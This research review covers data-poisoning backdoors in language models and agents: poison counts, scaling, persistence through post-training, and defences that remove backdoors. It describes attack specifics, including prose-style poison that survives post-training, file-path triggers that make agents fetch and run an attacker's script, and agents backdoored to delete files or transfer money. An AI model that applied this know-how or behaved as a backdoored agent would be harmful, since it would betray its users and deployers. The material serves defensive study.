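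The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor depended partly on how they were grouped. In each training step, the training program processes a batch of examples (1,024 sequences, for Pythia) and adjusts the weights once. Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poisoned. The frequency hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. But when half of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more of them than when a tenth was, although it needed slightly fewer steps.

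The researchers hypothesise that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments to the weights. Five hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce a single adjustment, whereas the same examples spread over 500 batches produce 500, each starting from the weights the last one left. The optimisers that most developers use would help to explain this, because they rescale every adjustment, so ten times as much poison in a batch doesn't move the weights ten times as far. The researchers leave the hypothesis for others to test. If the hypothesis is right, it makes more sense to count the training steps that include poison than the poisoned documents. The two counts are nearly the same in a realistic attack, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus nearly always fall into separate batches.

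Another of their tests fits the same idea. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held equal. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches. Those batches held about 4,100 examples, many more than 250, but took only four training steps. Four times as much earlier training on clean text gave the model no noticeable resistance.

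Clean training after the poison slowly weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell in every case, at speeds that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two by step 3,000. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they don't draw a conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. In a separate run, five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining left a backdoor that decayed roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Responses to phrases that merely resembled the trigger disappeared much faster. Poisoned documents that come early in training may therefore leave a weaker backdoor, but one that a tester is less likely to set off by accident.

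### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can test a wide range of sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total, training it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They did the same with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also trained it to switch to German when the trigger appeared. The German backdoor began to work more than 80% of the time at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

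They then had a program search for formulas that fit the results. For Llama, with *n* examples in total and *β* of them poisoned, it found

success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^*β* · ln *n* stays the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so the attacker has to add

ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned examples to make up for a hundredfold increase in the data. This formula shouldn't bear much weight. Souly and colleagues warn that many different ones fit the same points, and the one they print for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, where the actual German runs took 50 to 90 (rounding of the coefficients may be to blame). But the weak dependence on *n* is visible in the runs without any formula.

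Other choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were used. Most experiments pick poisoned examples at random, so an attacker who chose them carefully could probably succeed with fewer than those experiments needed.

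The Llama runs always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. Only the harmless material, such as ordinary questions and answers, grew a hundredfold, and it has little to do with either refusing or complying. The runs therefore don't show that 100,000 extra refusals would have had as little effect on the backdoor.

### What clean data dilutes

Training on 20 times as much clean text doesn't remove the backdoor. A plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. Each poisoned document trains the model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase, while clean documents can weaken that habit only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks. The slow decay in Pythia is about what one would expect from this. Clean text can counteract a planted opinion without a trigger more directly, because some of it covers the same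 subject. This would explain why the strength of the Phantom Transfer poison, which mostly spread general attitudes, depended on its share of the data and not on the number of examples.

A quantity that does depend on the share is the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens, with matching clean models for comparison. Their poison was much like that of Souly and colleagues: conversations in which a trigger leads to gibberish or to French. But they tested the models only on clean text. Writing *ε* for the poison rate, they measured

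Δ(*ε*) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and found that it roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ *C* · *ε^a*. The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and during training.

The exponent puzzled them, because a simple argument gives *a* = 2. Suppose clean training has brought the weights to the bottom of a smooth valley, where the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) is lowest. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*. The ground is flat at the bottom of a valley, so the loss rises with the square of that distance, as *ε*². Halder and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no fractional exponent can occur. They suggest that real training escapes the argument because text contains many rare but informative patterns, which a model takes a long time to learn. Longer training picks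 up more of them, and also gives the poison more time to act. If the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^(−*β*), where *β* is now an exponent, and the poison's influence grows as *T^γ*, the two balance at a point where

*a* = 2*β* / (*β* + *γ*)

which is less than 2 and need not be whole. They prove this for a simplified model, and its application to language models rests on assumptions that they leave open.

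None of this conflicts with a constant count, because Halder and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets on text without the trigger, while Souly and colleagues measured what it does when the trigger appears. Both patterns can hold in the same training run. From the smallest to the largest model in the table above, the share of the training data that 250 documents make up falls by a factor of 22. If *a* were 1, the damage to general quality would also fall 22-fold (leaving aside the effect of model size on *C*), while the backdoor would stay as strong as before. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and warn that their law may not extend to very low ones, so it can't be relied on to calculate the damage from 250 documents. The direction is still bad news for developers, because a working backdoor shows up less in ordinary measures of quality as the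 training set grows.

### Whether larger models learn backdoors more easily

In the main runs of Souly and colleagues, the larger models were also trained on more data, so two effects could have cancelled out. The extra clean data might dilute the poison somewhat, but larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so less poison might be enough to backdoor them. Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and Souly and colleagues regard their results as consistent with that.

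Their extra runs used half and double the usual amount of text while keeping the model the same, which isolates the effect of the data. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents across this fourfold range, so dilution seems to have little effect. If that is right and larger models learn from fewer examples, the number of documents needed should fall as models grow. The backdoor's late start in the 600-million-weight model may be a sign of this, but the results for the 7-billion and 13-billion models look almost identical.

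Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, isolated the effect of model size more cleanly. They trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, which kept both the count and the share constant. The backdoor made a command-line agent run an attacker's command. With a piece of ordinary text as the trigger, the model with 0.6 billion weights produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts after post-training, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. Results varied widely between random seeds (24% to 84% for the middle model), but the trend also appeared with a second trigger. Because they measured success after post-training, the larger models may have learned the backdoor better in pretraining, lost less of it in post-training, or both.

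The pattern is much less consistent across models from different developers. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to install several backdoors in models from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One that suppresses refusals worked well at 8 and 12 billion weights and poorly at 4 billion and below, as Bowen and colleagues would predict. But one that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion and mostly failed on Llama-3.1-8B, and one that slants the model's tone failed at 7 and 70 billion but worked at sizes in between. Differences in how developers trained these models probably account for some of this variation. There is decent evidence that size helps the attacker within one model family, but size is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular model is vulnerable.

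### More demanding backdoors

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and does little harm. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour, even where their share of the training data doesn't matter.

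The most systematic of these studies is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight version of the open-weight model Qwen3 to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, while still doing what the user asked. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that criterion, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. *SilentCall* therefore also found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it needed more than ten times as many as the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of the gap may come from the stricter criterion and a different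 training method.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer watching the loss could not tell from it how well the backdoor worked.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples does affect whether the backdoor stays hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The model needs enough clean examples to learn when *not* to misbehave. In pretraining, the developer supplies the clean text, so the attacker doesn't have to.

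Hu and colleagues tested 250 pretraining documents with their command-running backdoor, and it never fired in the finished agents at any of the three sizes. These documents were only about 200 tokens long, which makes the result less directly comparable with that of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 longer documents contain as many tokens as 2,500 of these. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

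| Backdoor | Training | Too few | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining, up to 13 billion weights | 100 | 250 |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Not stated | 50 to 90, for 80% success |
| Leaking credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 4 billion weights | Under 750 | Usually about 1,000, for 90% success |
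| Running a command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining and post-training, 4 billion weights | 250 | 2,500 for 1.4% of prompts, about 500,000 for 20% |

The last row comes from single runs. The run with 250 documents used ordinary text as its trigger, and the others used a rare string. With the rare string, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so the low figures are mostly noise. A version with 1.7 billion weights and a smaller training set reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents. These runs are too few and too erratic to show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for harmful actions by agents, but they do show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

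The other large gap in the original work is post-training. Souly and colleagues write that they did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of it. In a simplified test on the German backdoor, reported in an appendix, they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples cut the success rate sharply in GPT-3.5-turbo, to below 30%, and the full set of 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These results are encouraging, but the test favored the defender because the corrective examples targeted the payload directly, and a real developer doesn't know what the payload is.

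Souly and colleagues trained models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, about a 43-fold range. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 38 times as many as their largest run. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern breaks down before that point. But many developers also train on well over 20 tokens per weight, and the experiments went no higher than 40.

### What the count changes for attackers and defenders

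Anthropic argues that publishing these results helps defenders more than attackers. Its first reason is that the attacker has to act before the defender. Once the poisoned pages are in the corpus, the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model, using methods invented after the attacker wrote the pages. This advantage lasts as long as the developer keeps the data, because a company that learns of a new kind of poison can then search last year's corpus for it.

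But only whoever holds the corpus has this advantage, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model usually has just the weights. The advantage also depends on the poison having some feature to search for. Long runs of random tokens are about the easiest poison to find, and a developer that has a language model rewrite its web pages would remove most of them without searching for them. Hu and colleagues got their best results from ordinary prose that describes the trigger and the command as if they were a routine fact about some software. Such documents worked better than imitation conversations and have no distinctive format. The pretraining backdoor in the table that needs fewer documents is thus also the one that existing filters are more likely to stop, and an attacker who has to get past those filters would probably need more than 250.

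Anthropic's second reason is that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem. The hard part is getting any chosen text into the corpus at all, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. How well this holds depends on the attacker. If each page has only some chance of getting in, the expected number of attempts is

attempts ≈ documents needed / P(included)

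so the count and the difficulty of access multiply. At the rate of one in 25 that Graf and colleagues' figures imply for comments, 250 documents take about 6,300 comments, and the 154,800 documents that the 0.1% assumption demands for a 13-billion-weight model take 3.9 million. For this attacker, the new result is the difference between a modest spam campaign and an enormous one.

The estimate of 6,300 attempts may be too low because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, against 1,680 tokens for the poisoned documents. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than the number of documents, matching the documents' 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments in the corpus and about 210,000 attempts. Nobody has tested which number matters, though the experiment would only require training on the same amount of poisoned text split into pieces of different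 lengths.

The longer page is doubtful for a similar reason. If all its text went into one batch, it would adjust the weights only once, which the Pythia results suggest is an inefficient use of poison. A developer that cuts long documents into pieces and shuffles them would spread the poison out again, which would help the attacker. So Anthropic's point is strongest for an attacker who controls a whole site that developers reliably collect, and who could always have published thousands of pages there. For everyone else, a lower count reduces the work of the attack in direct proportion.

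## What further training does to a backdoor

Every round of training after pretraining changes the weights, including those that hold a backdoor. A backdoor that a stranger plants by poisoning the pretraining data therefore has to survive post-training, and often fine-tuning by a firm that downloads the model. The stranger cannot see or influence either stage.

### What each stage of post-training changes

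Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the good answers that the developer supplies for a set of requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

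Further training can leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears during that training. Reinforcement learning can only discourage answers that the model writes, and a model with a well-made backdoor writes the payload only after the trigger. If no training task contains the trigger, the model never writes the payload, so the payload never gets a low score. Worked examples and preference pairs have the same gap when none of them includes a request with the trigger in it.

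Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because the same weights serve many purposes. Let *f* be the log-probability that the model produces the payload after the trigger, and let *g* be the gradient of *f*, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise *f* fastest. If a clean training step moves the weights by a small amount Δ, then

change in *f* ≈ *g* · Δ

When the clean examples are unrelated to the backdoor, this product is close to zero and the backdoor stays, apart from slow decay like the decay Souly and colleagues saw under clean pretraining. When the clean examples teach the opposite of the payload, the product is negative and the backdoor weakens. An attacker wants the product to be positive, so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cui and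 colleagues from the same year that aligns the gradients of poisoned examples with those of clean tasks, so that the backdoor lasts through several rounds of fine-tuning.

### Early tests of persistence

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date, and code with security holes when the prompt gave the following year. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and found that the backdoor could persist through all three, most strongly in the largest models.

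In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Huang and colleagues summarise the result as a warning that this may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour. This could happen if the testers find only prompts that resemble the trigger. Training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those prompts, but the real trigger still works. The developer would see fewer and fewer failures and could easily conclude that the training had succeeded.

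Zhang and colleagues object that the poisoning in *Sleeper Agents* used large amounts of malicious data in a separate fine-tuning stage after pretraining. A checkpoint's publisher could do this, though a stranger on the web couldn't, so the result is directly relevant to a firm that downloads a model from someone it doesn't know.

Zhang and colleagues tested the stranger's attack by poisoning pretraining data, then applying clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three attacks survived. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and some finished models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another backdoor made the model copy out its private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it leaked more text than a handwritten attack did from clean models. The third attack had no trigger and made the models favor certain products or false claims. In Graf and colleagues'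 experiments, by contrast, a planted preference mostly disappeared after clean instruction training. The results might differ because Zhang and colleagues' largest model had over five times as many weights as Graf and colleagues', or because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations much like the test questions.

The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, probably because the post-training data included harmful requests with safe answers, which teach the opposite behavior. Nothing in that data teaches a model not to write gibberish after a strange string. But the trigger still had an effect on the poisoned models, which often responded to it with incoherent text that a safety classifier doesn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had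 too little pretraining to learn to give a coherent harmful answer, so a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

Hu and colleagues measured their command-running backdoor after every stage of training, from pretraining to the finished agent. After the poisoned pretraining, their three models, all with the Qwen3 architecture, went through the same clean post-training. It used about 144,000 worked examples of terminal commands, general requests and safe answers, followed by DPO on 9,369 pairs of safety-related answers and by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

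The payload was a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to memorise only one address, and the attacker can change the script there at any time, even long after the model is in use.

They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to slip into something the agent will read, such as a support ticket or a log. The other was any file path that contains a certain company's name. The second is more worrying because the company's own machines supply it, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the pages are in the corpus.

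The table gives the results for the 4-billion-weight model when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Each figure is the share of test prompts on which the payload appeared at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

| After | Ordinary path | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
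| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor far easier to trigger. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the chat format used for the test requests, and fine-tuning taught it that format. Before post-training, the three runs with the path trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Afterward, they ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%. Even a developer who knew the trigger could have concluded that the poison had barely worked if they had tested only the pretrained checkpoint.

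DPO made almost no difference, unsurprisingly, since its data concerned safety in conversation. Reinforcement learning lowered the rare-string figure a little. That training used only 200 single-step tasks and ran for eight or nine hours on four processors, which is tiny compared with what large developers do, so it isn't strong evidence about their reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues also note that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning.

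Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned agents produced the payload 0.0% of the time on an independent set of clean command-line requests, and at most 0.06% of the time on the rare-string tests with the string removed. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The tests behind the 92.7% and 10.5% figures differed in their requests as well as their triggers. The requests with the path trigger asked the agent to set something up from a given path, and one published example mentions a remote setup script, so fetching and running a script is a natural response. The requests with the rare string were unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. Some of the gap probably comes from how well the payload fits the request.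 It would help to know how often the agents produce the payload when a setup request contains some other company's path, but the controls that Hu and colleagues describe are ordinary shell tasks and don't test this.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The figures above come from poison that states the rule in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. With the same amount of poison in this form, the finished 4-billion-weight agent's rate was 3.2% for the path trigger and 0.0% for the rare string.

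Their explanation is that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which clean post-training weakens because it contains many conversations that teach other habits for the same kind of situation. A stated rule teaches the model a fact about the world. Post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts that fact and leaves it largely intact, so the agent can use it later, even in a format that no poisoned document used.

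This is a hypothesis, and the chat format could account for part of the difference. The demonstrations used 32 public chat formats but not the finished agent's own, on the assumption that an attacker wouldn't know it. However, the path trigger worked about equally well on paths from the poisoned documents (92.2% after supervised fine-tuning) and on paths the model had never encountered (92.0%). This favours the hypothesis, because it shows that the model had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

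### What "at least once in 32 tries" measures

If the payload appears with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 32 is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

With *p* at 1%, this is about 27.5%, so a rare event can yield a respectable success rate on this measure. Hu and colleagues also published the rate per try, so readers can check how much of each result comes from repetition.

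| Agent and trigger | Rate per try | At least once in 32, if every try had that rate | At least once in 32, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion weights, path | 50.9% | Over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion, path | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion, path | 0.7% | 20.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 1.8% | 44.1% | 10.5% |

The measured figures are all lower than the formula gives because *p* varies between prompts and between training runs. If half the prompts always produced the payload and half never did, the rate would be 50% per try and still 50% after 32 tries. The rare-string result partly resembles this extreme case, since all of the payloads came from 10.5% of the prompts, and the rate on those prompts was about 17% per try (1.8 divided by 10.5).

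The relevant number of tries depends on the attack. An agent that thousands of people use will encounter a common file path many times, and the attacker needs only one success, so 32 tries is, if anything, too low. An attacker who plants the rare string on a page that one agent will read once should expect to succeed about 1.8% of the time.

### Reading the two document counts together

The backdoored agent that ran an attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts was trained on far more poison than the 250 documents reported to backdoor a model of any size, so the two results together don't show that 250 documents are enough to produce such an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their corpus, which was 100 million tokens, or about half a million short documents. That is more than 200 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents contained. If one comment in 25 reaches the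 corpus, an attacker would have to post about 12.5 million comments to plant half a million documents.

The better comparison is with Hu and colleagues' single run on 2,500 documents (about 500,000 tokens), where the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. That could be as few as 14 payloads in 32,000 tries. The agent never produced the payload without the trigger, so the poison had some effect, but the result is too noisy to conclude more than that a trace of the backdoor survived.

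At roughly the same number of poisoned tokens, one study got a strong backdoor and the other got almost none. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish in pretrained models, while Hu and colleagues tested for an exact command in agents that had gone through three further stages of training. Hu and colleagues also used much shorter documents. We can't tell from these two studies how much each difference contributed, but Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO with one million poisoned tokens, only twice the smallest number used for the agents. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor made with so few poisoned tokens, and a good part of the gap is probably because an exact command is harder to implant than gibberish. Someone could test this directly by putting Souly and colleagues' models through Hu and colleagues' post-training.

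For now, 250 poisoned documents is a fair estimate of what it takes to make a pretrained model write gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can make a finished agent do something harmful. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is known to be enough to do that, though an attacker might need far less.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is a poor cure

If a firm suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor, fine-tuning the model on clean examples may not remove it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with five kinds of backdoor that made it refuse legitimate requests. On average, the backdoors worked 82.0% of the time before treatment and 82.7% of the time after full fine-tuning on 200 clean examples.

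Li and Kim also looked for where a backdoored model stores the behaviour. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes the information at each token separately. Undoing all the changes that poisoning had made to the MLP layers removed the backdoor, while undoing all the changes to the attention layers did not. But the backdoor survived when they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks, and even when they shuffled the changes between blocks. The model apparently stores many copies of the association, so a little extra training that disturbs some of them leaves others intact.

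Many firms fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small addition to them. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) examines why this rarely removes a backdoor from the frozen weights. Luong and Chen found that the addition's singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions, are far smaller than those of the pretrained weights. The addition is therefore too weak to cancel their response to the trigger. It also aligns poorly with the directions that the clean task uses and still overlaps with those that respond to the trigger. Luong and Chen derive a strength above which an addition could in theory suppress the backdoor, and find that standard LoRA rarely reaches it. Their modified version strengthens and redirects the addition to bring it closer to that threshold.

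Further training works somewhat better against a backdoor in the LoRA addition itself, which people share as a separate file called an adapter. In Li and Kim's tests, further training of a poisoned adapter on the same 200 examples cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors to 52.3%. This training changed the poisoned weights directly and used a learning rate 20 times higher than the full fine-tuning did.

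### Searching inside the model for the payload

Adversarial training has trouble with backdoors because testers can't find the trigger among all possible prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the search inside the model. As the model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, its activations. A program looks for a small disturbance δ to these activations that makes a bad response as likely as possible, and training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model prefers the good response anyway:

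minimise over θ the maximum over small δ of loss(θ, δ)

A trigger works by changing the model's activations. If the program can find a similar change directly, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

The researchers tried this on models that others had backdoored to give harmful answers when certain keywords appeared. The defender didn't know the keywords and had only a separate collection of harmful text as a rough guide to the payload. In every case they tested, the method removed the backdoor much better than the alternatives did, and they found no substantial sign that the models got worse on requests without the trigger.

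This is probably the most appealing approach when the defender can guess what the attacker wants. It's easy to guess that an attacker would want a chatbot to give harmful answers. Guessing is much harder for a coding assistant whose payload is a working program that contacts the wrong server, because code can be subtly wrong in many ways and the defender has to supply examples of the flaw the attacker chose.

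### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

If different backdoors rely on the same mechanisms inside a model, a defender might be able to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then training the second one away. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this after finding that backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model even when their triggers differ. The approach is attractive because, as *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) points out, earlier removal methods typically need the trigger, a clean model for comparison or a lot of computing power.

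Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments to test how reliable the procedure is. They backdoored agents built on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model to delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions whenever a trigger appeared, such as a certain city, a range of network addresses or a request in French. Each backdoor worked almost 100% of the time and never activated without its trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned a second backdoor, with a different combination of trigger and action, into the same model.

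Adding the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. The next most common outcome was rerouting, where the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. The rest survived partly or completely. A defender who stopped here would also have left the new backdoor in the model.

The researchers then trained the second backdoor away, using examples in which its trigger appears and the agent behaves well. In one version of this training, the agents learned to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, they learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The agents that learned to ignore the trigger had a completion rate about 4 percentage points lower on ordinary tasks, on a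 benchmark where the untouched model completed 50% to 69%.

The full procedure cleared 35 of 40 models. If one in 100 downloaded agents contained a backdoor of this kind, and the same rate applied, about one in 800 would still contain it afterwards. That's a worthwhile reduction, but the 5% threshold for counting a model as cleared is generous. A backdoor that still worked 4% of the time would have a 73% chance of working at least once in 32 independent tries.

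Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four of them into a model together, the second fine-tuning step removed only about 36%. Training away the defender's own backdoor then removed 19 of the 21 that remained. Even when they assumed that the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly, another backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 measurements. Training against the network-address trigger was the least effective at removing the others.

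When the two backdoors had triggers of the same type, such as two cities, the original backdoor never kept its own action after the second fine-tuning step. The researchers had trained their agents to write a phrase that announced the trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think this shared phrase made the old trigger set off the new action. The pattern may not hold against a real attacker, who has no reason to include such a phrase.

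Traces of the original backdoor remained inside the model after the behaviour was gone, and the agent still detected the trigger to some extent. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words each layer of a model makes more likely. When a cleaned agent had just encountered the original trigger and was about to respond normally, words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers.

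### The removal methods in the news

In November 2026, the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) described three new ways to disarm backdoors. The most ambitious, which Li and Kim published in March, requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. It also relies on practice backdoors, though it never removes them through training.

The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. In each pair, one copy trains on clean examples plus a practice backdoor, with a different trigger and behaviour each time, and the other trains on the clean examples alone. Subtracting their weights gives

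Δᵢ = θᵢ(practice backdoor) − θᵢ(clean)

Both copies started from the same model, so anything they share, including an attacker's backdoor, largely cancels out, leaving the change that comes from learning a backdoor. The defender scores each small group of weights by how large this change is and how well its direction agrees across the six pairs. The defender treats the top-scoring groups as suspect, resets them in the original model, and then fine-tunes that model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

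On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model, this cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 82.0% to 6.7%. The best alternative, storing the weights at lower precision, left it at 43.6%. The treatment was less effective on the 13-billion-weight model, where the success rates of the five backdoors fell from 75–100% to 19–32%. The results for another payload, which changed the tone of answers, look even better, partly because two of the five backdoors on each model worked less than 7% of the time before treatment.

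Li and Kim describe the method as finding a signature that different backdoors share, but their own test of the scoring casts some doubt on this. Scoring by the size of the change alone left a success rate of 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% from the full score, while scoring by agreement alone left 77.0%. Including agreement improved general accuracy by about half a point but did not help remove backdoors. The method may work mainly because it resets the parts of the model that change most easily under this kind of training.

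A real defender would also struggle to choose what share of the units to reset. Li and Kim reset 3% of the relevant units in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, and they could check the result because they knew the triggers. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor is left. Whether anyone could prove that none is left is a separate mathematical question.

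Another method in Antipov's report helps a developer who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data, but not a firm that has only the finished model. The developer adds a few extra modules during fine-tuning, steers any backdoor into one of them, and switches that module off before release. In most tests on four model families, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10% or less.

The remaining one cleans adapters by finding the directions through which a backdoor acts and removing them from the adapter's weights. This cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a procedure of this type. It runs an adapter on 12 ordinary prompts, with and without each of six added phrases, finds the direction in which the outputs differ most, and deletes that direction. If one of the phrases is the trigger, the deleted direction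 should belong largely to the backdoor. Otherwise, it could be part of the skill the adapter was made for, and the calculation can't distinguish between these cases.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, compare the adapter with the base model it was built for, so they don't need to guess phrases. They found that planting a backdoor distorts the adapter's directions relative to the base model, and their method corrects the distortion in under 20 seconds. It worked against five attacks on three models. The firm must already trust the base model, so the method suits someone who adds a stranger's adapter to a model from a known developer.

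### What removal does to a model's abilities

Researchers often check for damage with multiple-choice tests, which may understate it. In Li and Kim's experiments, one poisoning attack lowered the smaller LLaMA model's average on eight such tests from 66.3% to 62.8%, but lowered its score for written conversation from 6.27 to 3.52 out of 10. Their treatment raised the conversation score to 5.68. Plain fine-tuning on the same 200 clean examples raised it to 5.76, so the examples probably caused the recovery. On school mathematics problems, the treated model scored 17.6%, better than the poisoned model's 13.6% but well below the original's 23.0%.

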